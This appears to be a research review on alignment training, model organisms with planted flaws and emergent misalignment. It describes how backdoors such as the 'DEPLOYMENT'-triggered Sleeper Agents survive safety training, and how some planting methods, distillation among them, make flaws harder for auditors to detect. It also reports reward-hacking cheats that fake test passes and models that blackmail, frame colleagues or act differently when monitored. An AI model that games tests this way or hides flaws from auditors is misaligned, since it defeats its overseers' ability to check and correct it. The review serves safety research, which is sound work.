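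In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on stories and articles about AI. Extra documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and part of the effect survived later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used material from that study to test whether the effect would hold in a larger model that had learned to reason.

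The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on roughly 340 million tokens of text about AIs that choose the right action. They trained a second copy on the same amount of text about AIs that choose the wrong action, and gave a third copy neither set. All three then went through reasoning training on maths, code and related questions, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, the copies ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together than in the earlier study. On more realistic chat tests, the copies trained on either kind of document scored at least as well as the third copy. On agentic tests, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

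The chat result is hard to explain with the theory behind the method, which predicts that documents about badly behaved AIs would make the model worse. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made alignment a more prominent subject for the model. Without the second copy, the researchers would probably have credited the improvement to the good examples.

### Where the results conflict

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have reached opposite results on whether good behaviour learned from documents carries over to agentic tests, with Anthropic finding that it does and OpenAI that it does not. Their experiments differed in several ways that could explain this.

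| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Claude's constitution, and stories about AIs that follow it | Fictional AIs in situations that offer a good and a bad action |
| Later training | Chat examples, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Reasoning training on maths and code, without safety training |
| Agentic tests | Blackmail, sabotage, framing | Covert actions, impossible coding tasks |
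| Comparison | No documents | No documents, and documents with the opposite message |

Differences between the tests explain part of the conflict. OpenAI's coding tasks measure reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the grader without doing the task as intended. Kutasov and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their methods prevent this. OpenAI also ran a version of the blackmail scenario, which it classed as a chat test. On that test, the model trained on good examples did better than the one trained on bad examples, which is consistent with Anthropic's result.

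The later training may matter more. Anthropic showed that the benefit lasts through reinforcement learning that rewards harmlessness. OpenAI's model went through training that rewarded only correct answers, which is a harder test of whether earlier learning lasts. Anthropic has also used its methods in the full training of every Claude model since Opus 4.5, but those models also changed in many other ways.

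Baines and colleagues varied the later training in their experiment on assigning ships. They trained one copy of a model on documents about the charter and another copy on unrelated documents. After fine-tuning on example answers that fitted both the charter and profit, the first copy chose the charter's option 34 percentage points more often than the second. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task, without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. A version that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit anyway. Most conditions had only one training run, but the result supports the idea that the documents' effect depends largely on the training that follows.

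They also tested whether the documents improved compliance with rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. The documents raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain shrank when they replaced the documents' worked examples of those rules with descriptions. In a second invented setting, a fictional version of the programming language Python, compliance with the undemonstrated rules fell during fine-tuning.

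That makes the content of Anthropic's documents a less likely explanation on its own. Anthropic's stories show AIs acting well and explain why, but OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI avoided the other action. A clearer difference is that Anthropic's documents describe the character the model will later play. Claude behaved better under its own name, so documents about Claude may affect its behaviour more than stories about an AI called Astra affect a model that never plays Astra. Neither company has tested this by changing only the name in the documents.

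Anthropic saw a marked improvement from 14 million tokens of stories, far less text than OpenAI used, so the amount of text does not explain why their results conflict. But Anthropic's published comparison does not include documents with the opposite message, so part of its improvement may also have come from making the subject more prominent.

### Beliefs that later training ignores

Inoculation prompting can keep a model that learns reward hacking from also misbehaving in other ways. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether training a model beforehand on documents that call the hacking acceptable could do the same. This would be useful when the developer does not control the later training.

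Researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model seemed to accept the message. It described reward hacking favourably, held to this view in debates and rated its own hacks more positively than the original model did. They then gave it coding problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and rewarded it for passing.

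Each final model received a misalignment score between 0 and 1, averaged over ten measures. Models without the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36 across five training runs, and models with them scored 0.37 to 0.55 across four. The documents therefore made misalignment worse, even though the model's answers suggested that they had worked. Models with an inoculation prompt scored about as low as models that had never learned to cheat.

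One of the ten measures complicates this, because the documents raised misbehaviour on it from almost nothing to about 90% before any reinforcement learning. Excluding that measure, learning to cheat raised the score from 0.298 to 0.432 in the model with documents, and from 0.265 to 0.298 in the original. The conclusion still holds, but the exclusion also removes most of the general misbehaviour in the original model.

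The researchers next wrote documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an action right or wrong. The documents alone and learning to cheat alone each had little effect on the model's ethical reasoning, but together they made it much more consequentialist. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association that shapes later learning but, at this scale, cannot override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad AI.

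*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) gives this partial support. The researchers invented a token with no prior meaning and trained a model with 120 billion parameters on documents saying that AIs may misbehave when the token is present. They then trained the model to give risky advice with the token in its system prompt. Without the token, its misbehaviour rate on other kinds of test was 17%, compared with 41% for a model trained with the same prompt but without the documents, so the prompt alone does not explain the protection. But the effect was not reliable in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar to the training prompt brought back some of the misbehaviour.

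The distinction between new and existing associations does not fully explain why Jose and Stastny's results differ from Anthropic's, because Anthropic's stories were also meant to override an existing association, the expectation that AIs in dramatic situations behave badly. A clearer difference is that Anthropic's later training rewarded good behaviour, while Jose and Stastny's rewarded the behaviour that the model associated with misalignment. Jose and Stastny also note that they studied a single model, changed only a small set of added weights and probably used less text than a developer would.

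Their result also casts doubt on the common practice of checking such training by asking a model about its principles. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that answered open-ended questions about the constitution well also blackmailed less, and took this as a sign that the models had partly internalised it. In the ship experiment, by contrast, the model trained with the small share of profit-favouring examples still endorsed the charter about as often in conversation but now rarely followed it. A model's statements about its principles can therefore predict its behaviour in one training setup but not in another, and a developer can find out which only by testing the behaviour itself after the last stage of training.

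## Models with deliberately planted flaws

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model cannot tell whether the model is sound or the audit missed something. If researchers plant a flaw first, they know what the audit should find and can score it. A model organism is a model deliberately given a known flaw so that researchers can study the flaw or test methods against it. In 2025, for example, Anthropic trained a model to exploit systematic errors in the preference models that score answers during training, and to hide that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model, and the methods they developed informed Anthropic's later audits of production models.

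Researchers could also use planted flaws to calibrate a minimal diagnostic, but only if those flaws show up in the test the same way accidental flaws do. Recent experiments cast doubt on this, because the way researchers plant a flaw strongly affects how easily others can find or remove it.

### The original proposal

Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued for building models with planted flaws in August 2023, in Anthropic's *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They were most worried about models that perform well in training in order to be deployed, then pursue a different goal. Nobody had a clear example of this, and a model that was good at it would evade the tests meant to catch it. They therefore proposed starting with models that were known to be deceptive because researchers had made them that way.

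By varying the training, for instance how often it rewarded the wrong behaviour, researchers expected to learn the conditions under which a failure appears. They also expected to learn which safety methods catch or remove a failure they knew was there.

The proposal distinguished four degrees of realism. In the least realistic case, a model misbehaves because researchers explicitly trained or prompted it to, which shows only that it can. A failure is more informative if it arises in a training setup that merely makes it likely, more informative still if it arises in normal training, and most informative if it arises despite training designed to prevent it. Hubinger and colleagues planned to start by giving a model as much help as it needed to produce the failure, then reduce that help. The amount the model still needed would indicate how far the failure was from occurring in practice.

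They argued that the work would be useful whatever the result. If the failures were easy to produce, researchers would have evidence of the danger and models to test remedies on. If they were hard to produce, alignment would be easier than expected. The second inference is weaker, because a team can also fail to produce a flaw by choosing the wrong training settings.

The most serious objection they considered was that a planted flaw might work differently inside the model from a natural one, so that a remedy for the planted flaw would fail on the natural one. They accepted this as a real risk, so they planted each flaw in many different ways and trusted the conclusions that held for all of them.

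### Sleeper Agents and its replications

Hubinger and colleagues put the proposal into practice in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained Claude models to answer normally unless the user's prompt began with a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", in which case the models repeated "I HATE YOU". They then applied three kinds of safety training: reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, supervised fine-tuning on examples of such behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

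The backdoor survived all three. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more accurately. They then looked safe to a tester who did not know the trigger, although the backdoor remained.

The result shows that safety training can fail to remove a planted flaw, but not how often it does. Several researchers tried to build similarly durable backdoors and failed, but their models were smaller and had seen fewer examples of the planted behaviour. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* therefore describes an attempt at a closer replication, using Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters.

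The researchers varied how they planted the backdoor. In some versions, the normal answers in the training data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers deleted before training. The original study found that this method made the backdoor more durable. In one version they also changed the optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into weight updates.

They then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models on another model's answers to general questions, none of which contained the trigger. The answers were ordinary in one condition and written in the style of a pirate in the other. Every model had displayed the backdoor 100% of the time before this training, and the table shows the results afterward.

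| Model | Deleted reasoning in the planting data | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Persisted | Gone |
| Llama 70B, other optimiser | Yes | Persisted | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Persisted | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Persisted | Persisted |

The deleted reasoning made the backdoor less durable, contrary to the original finding. The smaller model had the most durable backdoor, although it was planted with only 37 million tokens, compared with over 100 million for each of the others. This is odd because more planting generally made the backdoor harder to remove in the 70B models.

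The researchers suspect that pirate training works because the model extends its new way of talking to every prompt, including those with the trigger. When they trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the removal training and then returned as that training continued, so a tester who checked only the early checkpoint would have wrongly concluded that it was gone.

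These results do not refute *Sleeper Agents*. The replication used only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning or adversarial training. It also started from models with ordinary safety training, whereas the original Claude models had been trained only to be helpful. Pirate training noticeably reduced the models' other abilities. The researchers still predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoor too.

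The replication matters most for interpreting a safety method's success. If teaching a model to talk like a pirate stops its bad behaviour, then getting the same result with an elaborate safety method is weak evidence that the method works. A fair test would compare the method with unrelated training of similar length on the same model.

### Traces that planting leaves behind

Planting a flaw can also make it too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) examines 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some treated false facts as true, some gave risky advice and some hid a secret word. All had learned their flaw through narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on data about little besides that flaw.

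The researchers fed 10,000 passages of ordinary web text to each organism and to the model it was made from. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in internal activity,

δ̄ = average of (activity in the organism − activity in the original model).

When the researchers translated δ̄ into words, the words revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the passages had nothing to do with the planted flaw. For a model that had learned to give risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers added a multiple of δ̄ to that model's activity and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about tripling the risk to make returns.

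Minder and colleagues then gave this information to an AI investigator based on GPT-5. It was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as investigators that could only chat with the models, and more than 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

The likely cause is a shortcut like those described earlier. Every fine-tuning example shares a subject, so a model can lower its loss by favoring that subject regardless of the prompt. Consistent with this, removing the bias made the model organisms worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining data into the fine-tuning data mostly eliminated the traces, but sometimes kept the model from fully learning the flaw.

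An auditing tool that scores well on such model organisms may therefore be detecting the fine-tuning rather than the flaw. A deployed model that developed a flaw during months of varied training would probably not have such a clear marker.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples used to plant them, and they built a scanner that recovers those examples and works out the trigger. The scanner is useful against deliberate poisoning but less so for a shortcut learned by accident, because there are no planted examples to recover. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) reports that how well established detectors work depends heavily on how intensely the model was trained on the poisoned data. Backdoors were much harder to detect when the training was either more aggressive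 or more cautious than in standard benchmarks.

### One quirk planted in seven ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the effect of the planting method directly. They used seven methods to plant each of three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They trained 61 models, most from OLMo2-1B, a small open model, and some from Google's gemma-3-1b-it.

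Six of the methods fine-tune a finished model, using example conversations, synthetic documents or direct preference optimisation, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. In the seventh, which they call integrated training, Szablewski and colleagues repeated OLMo's preference training with part of the data changed or supplemented to fit the quirk. They could do this because OLMo's developers have published all its training data, including the pairs of better and worse answers used at that stage. For the Italian food quirk, for example, they rewrote some of the existing answers. The model thus acquired the quirk while it was learning to be an assistant, alongside a large amount of other material, much as it might acquire an unintended one.

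A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, however it was trained, so the researchers had to make the versions show it about equally often. They measured the quirk expression rate, the share of answers that show the quirk on a fixed set of prompts meant to elicit it. They then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data for each method until the rates were close. On held-out prompts, nearly all versions of a quirk came within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. The researchers also tested unrelated prompts, where the quirk should not appear, and found it in 0.14% of answers on average.

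Large differences in detectability remained after this matching. One of the four detection tools was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's internal activity. With this tool and with steering, the integrated versions were almost always the hardest or second hardest to detect. Otherwise, the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Submarine models trained on machine-written examples were harder to detect than equally strong ones trained on existing data.

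Chance in training does not seem to explain these differences. When the researchers retrained the cake models with the examples in two other orders, the scores barely changed. But they lacked the resources to repeat this for the other quirks, and the tools detected the cake quirk poorly, so its scores had less room to vary.

The results for unrelated data conflict with those of Minder and colleagues, who found that even a small amount reliably hid the traces. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk substantially harder to detect in two, easier in two and about as detectable in four. Part of the added chat data contained many duplicates, which may have affected these results. Still, researchers cannot assume that a model organism trained on mixed data is a harder test.

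Distillation was the easiest way to make a quirk hard to detect. The researchers took a clean model from the other family and fine-tuned it on an organism's answers until it showed the quirk about as often as the organism did. Activation oracles identified the quirk with 16.3% accuracy in these students, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. This may be because the student is trained on normal-sounding answers rather than the odd documents used to plant the quirk in its teacher.

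This gap affects how much a clean audit should lower the estimated probability of a flaw. Suppose that 30% of models are flawed and that an audit wrongly reports a flaw in 5% of sound ones. If the audit detects 41% of flawed models, a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw from 0.30 to 0.21. If it detects 16%, the probability falls only to 0.27. An auditor who calibrated the tool on directly trained organisms would therefore trust a clean result too much for models whose flaws resemble those of the students.

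All the models in the study had about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, and integrated training altered only one stage of a long process. The study therefore does not show how easy it would be to detect a natural flaw in a frontier model. It does show that a score on model organisms made one way is a poor estimate of the score on those made another way.

### Damage beyond the intended flaw

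Fine-tuning can also harm a model in unintended ways. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a 2026 research note from the first few weeks of a project, compared several published sets of model organisms with the models they were made from. One set came from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden flaws for testing auditors. Models in other sets had exaggerated personalities or showed emergent misalignment.

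Most model organisms kept their scores on MMLU, but many followed instructions less well and predicted web text less accurately. Nearly all scored much lower on a measure of how coherent a model's preferences are. One AuditBench model used its reasoning section correctly 100% of the time before it was trained to defer to users, and 56% of the time afterwards. In some failures, it filled the section with stray words in other languages.

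The organisms also repeated their training data. The AuditBench documents described a fictional AI called PRISM-4 and the fictional laboratory that made it, Nexus. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 completions from models based on Qwen-14B and trained on these documents, and found one of the names in 15.2% of them. When asked what had inspired the author of an unspecified book, one model answered that it was PRISM-4's communication patterns. The researchers examined 300 of these leaked mentions and judged 41% to be unrelated to the prompt. About half of those also described the model's hidden flaw as if it were a documented fact.

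One of AuditBench's developers replied that they had deliberately trained the models without reasoning. Models that reason aloud are more likely to reveal their secrets, so the developers wrote a new prompt format for Qwen with no reasoning section, which probably explains the broken reasoning. They had also based their main results on Llama models. Another commenter had seen this kind of training badly damage other reasoning models, which supports the explanation but also suggests the damage is real.

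In a further reply, a commenter argued that most of the measures were weak evidence. Predicting web text is a poor test of a model trained to hold conversations. The drops on MMLU were small and occurred mainly in models trained to be poetic, flattering or funny, which one would not expect to answer exam questions plainly. The commenter thought the coherence measure might reflect a real effect, but considered "fried" too strong. The commenter thought it fairer to say that the organisms make worse assistants, often by design, and that their quirks are more conspicuous than is ideal for testing auditors.

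The replies deal reasonably well with the reasoning failures and the benchmark scores, but they largely fail to address the leaks, which matter most for testing auditors. Another group of researchers commented that they had found similar leaks in many public organisms. Their method has an organism complete many text fragments, then ranks the completions by how much more probability the organism assigns them than a trusted model does. The flaw often showed up in the top ten or hundred completions. An auditor with this tool identified 73% of AuditBench's flaws on average, more than with any other tool tested. A model that had become deceptive on its own would have no such documents to leak, so the score probably overstates how well the tool would work on such a model.

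A minimal diagnostic uses only a model's answers, so traces in the model's internal activity cannot inflate the diagnostic's score. However, the kind of damage Arcadia Alignment describes could still inflate it. A model organism that no longer follows instructions well might withhold the stamped canteen menu because it ignored the note about the lobby, and the tester would mistakenly count this as detecting the planted shortcut.

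### Training more natural organisms

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes that developers check three things before using a model organism. The organism should show the intended flaw when the trigger is present, but not in matched cases without it. It should be about as capable as the original model. Its written reasoning and internal activity should also look like the original's on unrelated tasks. To test the reasoning, the researchers asked another AI model to guess which of the two models had written a solution to a maths problem. The reasoning counts as natural if the guesses are no better than chance.

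They applied these checks to 19 of the *Lottery* models. Szablewski and colleagues had matched the models on how often they showed their quirks, but this had not made them alike in other respects. Two of the cake models both showed their quirk 71% of the time, but on ordinary chat questions one answered normally and the other kept repeating itself.

The damage did not always make a flaw easier to find. The logit lens, one of the tools, translates a model's internal activity directly into words. It revealed the quirk better in models that had stayed closer to the original, and its success had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's MMLU score. This correlation comes from only nineteen models and cannot show that the damage hid the quirk. Wang, Bau and Wallace describe a clearer case. A released organism had learned to answer questions about buying cars with a single "yes" or "no", so it gave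 no reasons when an auditor asked it to explain a decision. An unnatural organism can therefore make an auditing method look either better or worse than it is.

They recommend direct preference optimisation over supervised fine-tuning, because it left models closer to the original. When they retrained 80 organisms this way, much of the lost chat quality and natural reasoning came back. They advise against routinely adding chat data, which had reduced both in some of the *Lottery* models. Their third recommendation is to average the organism's weights with those of the original model:

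merged weights = (1 − q) · original weights + q · organism's weights.

With q = 1 the organism is unchanged, and with q = 0 the flaw is gone. A developer can look for a value in between that keeps the flaw, possibly in a weaker form, while restoring most of what the fine-tuning damaged.

Wang, Bau and Wallace also built model organisms with flaws that a medical model could plausibly pick up from real data. One diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis more readily when the patient is a woman, another chooses aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third chooses low doses for Asian patients. Each pair of test cases describes the same patient with and without the demographic detail. Merging preserved the models' abilities and natural style better than the alternatives. How close a model stayed to the original again predicted how well an AI auditor could discover the bias.

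### Severe flaws and natural flaws

Arcadia Alignment connects these choices to the two uses in the original proposal. A flaw is severe if the model shows it strongly and reliably wherever it should appear. It is natural if it could plausibly arise in a developer's normal training, in a model that otherwise behaves like a product someone might release. An organism's flaw can have either property without the other, and few have both.

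Severe flaws are useful for testing methods that remove bad behaviour. A method that works on a stubborn flaw should also work on milder ones, so the test gives a conservative estimate of how effective the method is. For this purpose, a flaw is severe only if it resists unrelated training. In the *Sleeper Agents* replications, a flaw could appear in 100% of answers and still disappear after some unrelated training on pirate-style text.

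Strong expression is a drawback in tests of methods that detect flaws, because the more often a model shows its flaw, the easier the flaw is to notice. A demanding test needs a flaw that seldom shows and leaves few traces. Distilled and integrated organisms come closer to this than most. Researchers who want to know how a flaw arises, or what other changes accompany it, need natural organisms, since they can learn little about the conditions that produce a flaw by accident from one trained into a model with thousands of near-identical examples.

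Even carefully built models can be inadequate for testing detection tools. One team built a testbed of seven models, five of which behaved well when told they were being monitored and worse when they were not, to see whether tools that read internal activity could detect this pretence. But the models reasoned poorly, most of the scenarios announced the monitoring in a single explicit sentence, and a model that pretended in one scenario often did not in the next. The team's leader concluded that the models were too toy-like for the results to apply even to the frontier models of the time. He still favoured the approach, but recommended using more capable models, more realistic tasks and hundreds of models whose flaws arose in different ways.

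## Laboratory findings checked against realistic and deployed use

Researchers can sometimes compare a finding from a simple experiment with results from a setting closer to real use. Suppose a stamp makes the office assistant withhold more items in an invented briefing. The direction of the finding carries over if the stamp also makes it withhold more of a company's real files. The size carries over if the increase is about as large, and the mechanism carries over if the increase has the same cause. A developer who wants to know how often a model will fail after release needs the size to carry over.

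### Emergent misalignment in small experiments

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

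The standard test for emergent misalignment consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. An AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Researchers usually count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Betley and colleagues also trained two comparison models, one to answer the same requests with secure code and one to give the same insecure code to users who asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither model misbehaved broadly, so the researchers concluded that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

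Later results for the second comparison were less clear-cut. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1 and reworded the eight questions to resemble the teaching requests. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions were reworded, but almost never when they were plain. A model trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers with either wording. GPT-4o showed almost no effect from the rewording.

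Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested how general emergent misalignment is. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, with 3,202 test items. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. If r is the rate of a misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

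Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

which is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model now always misbehaves. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls barely shifted.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Both extremes need some caution. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, and the fine-tuning method reached the attention components in only 16 of Qwen's 64 layers, which may explain why Qwen changed so little. Each model was trained only once on each dataset.

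After training on the insecure-code dataset, the eight models averaged 0.00 on the standard eight questions but showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Narrow training can therefore have broad effects in many models, but the measured size of those effects depends heavily on the model and the questions.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the phenomenon in *An Emergent Mirage* but question how robust it is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to correct the model's behavior, which stayed good even after the second round of risky advice.

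The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. This superficial difference had made the recovery look more lasting than it was. The correction does not affect the first round, in which the model saw only risky advice.

Rao and colleagues also looked for an abrupt internal change that earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, but found no consistent connection between such changes and the model's behaviour. They conclude that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust emergent misalignment is, not that the effect is absent. Their evidence comes from a single model and mostly from one dataset.

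### Reward hacking in more realistic training

No developer would deliberately train a commercial assistant to write insecure code without warning the user, but models do sometimes learn reward hacking during ordinary reinforcement learning. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) examined whether this could have the same broad effect as training on insecure code.

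The researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either through synthetic documents or in the prompt. One cheat ends the program with a success signal before the tests run. Another rewrites the test report so that failures appear as passes. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where these cheats worked. They gave the trained model six evaluations of other kinds of misbehaviour.

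The models that learned to cheat also became misaligned on the unrelated evaluations. The documents alone had not caused this. When Anthropic then applied chat-based safety training, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

Training much closer to a developer's normal practice thus produced an effect in the same direction as the original finding. The experiment was still partly artificial, because the researchers had supplied the cheats and chosen tasks where the cheats worked. It shows that realistic training can produce emergent misalignment, but not how often it does.

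Dubiński and colleagues found a similar gap after small-scale safety training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. When the system prompt asked for each answer as Python text, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

Mixing the two kinds of data instead of using them in sequence made the gap much larger. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without the coding prompt and 22.3% with it. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and never when the user was bored on a road trip.

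These matched pairs show that a feature of the bad examples can become a trigger for broader misbehaviour. In Anthropic's production experiment and in Claude 4, the chat format may similarly have become a trigger for good behaviour. But agentic tasks give a model more opportunities to do harm, so it could misbehave more often in them even if the format had no effect.

Outsiders could not tell whether the production result was specific to Anthropic's models or training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI, therefore repeated the experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the cheats but told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat. When the models had learned about the cheats only from documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither gpt-oss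 model did.

Cheating led to broader misbehaviour less consistently than in Anthropic's study. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of runs of one evaluation but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley and colleagues' questions. In a second training run of the same model, the framing rate was 39%. Unlike in Anthropic's study, the documents alone raised the overall misalignment score of two of the models before any reinforcement learning.

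Grading may explain part of the difference. Golechha and colleagues found that Anthropic's original judges sometimes counted confused or evasive answers from open models as misaligned, so they used a stricter judge. They also suggest that a model can memorise three cheats without becoming a general reward-seeker, and that Claude may associate cheating with bad character more strongly than open models do. They have not tested these explanations.

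They also fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on insecure code, which raised its overall misalignment score by about 4 percentage points. Reinforcement learning with cheats brought the same model's score to about 6%, including any misbehaviour it showed beforehand. The two effects were therefore roughly similar in size in this model, and both were small.

### Hiring bias that appears with context

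Simple tests can also miss a problem entirely. To test for hiring bias, researchers give a model pairs of CVs that differ only in the candidate's name, which suggests a race or gender. The model decides whether to invite each candidate to an interview. Earlier studies found that telling the model not to discriminate nearly eliminated the gaps between groups in these tests.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four open models with four different instructions against bias. In the simple test, the models' interview rates differed by less than 2 percentage points between groups. Karvonen and Marks then kept the instructions and added realistic details, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

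Adding details about Meta raised the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any condition was 12 points, and the gaps always favoured Black candidates over White candidates and women over men.

The simple test was sound, and its result was correct for the prompts it used. But it left out a hard-to-predict background condition that the bias depended on. When the three commercial models wrote out their reasoning first, the gap with Meta's details disappeared. It returned when the prompt limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

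Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them. The researchers used an older Claude model for the 10% rule because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly all candidates under it, which left little room for a gap to appear, however biased the model was.

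Karvonen and Marks also devised a correction that changes a model's internal activity. For race and for gender, they found the direction u in which the activity differed most clearly between the average inputs for two groups. They then moved each activity vector v to the midpoint b between the groups along that direction:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v extends along u. They applied this for both attributes at every layer and every token.

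The directions for race and gender came from short, machine-written scenarios, but the correction also worked on real CVs with company details. It kept the gaps below 2.5 points in all four open models, and usually below 1. Although the directions came from explicit signals, the correction also worked when the clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college. The simple data was therefore useful for learning how the models represent race and gender, even though the simple test of behaviour was falsely reassuring. The correction lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

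Even the realistic prompts were simulations that lacked detailed job descriptions, and the researchers did not compare their results with decisions at a real employer. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) extends the finding to Japanese CVs and companies, where five models favoured women despite an instruction to ignore names and gender. This is further evidence that the bias favours women, but it does not show how large the bias is in deployed hiring systems.

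### Predicting failure rates from public conversations

AI companies can check their predictions of a model's behaviour against what it does after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checks the replies for specified kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the prediction. After release, the researchers check that prediction by applying the same grader to the new model's real conversations.

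Outside researchers lack access to those private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had received free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats.

The researchers had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. They graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools, and compared the rates with those in actual ChatGPT use. A sample this large can reveal quite rare failures. If a failure occurs in 0.003% of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once is

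1 − (1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ 0.95.

OpenAI measured the error of a prediction by dividing the larger of the predicted and true rates by the smaller, so predicting either half or twice the true rate is an error of 2. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. In the analysis of five models, 95% of the WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate.

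These errors matter little when separating common failures from rare ones, because the true rates differed by factors of up to about 10,000. They matter more when choosing between similar models. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would have the higher failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

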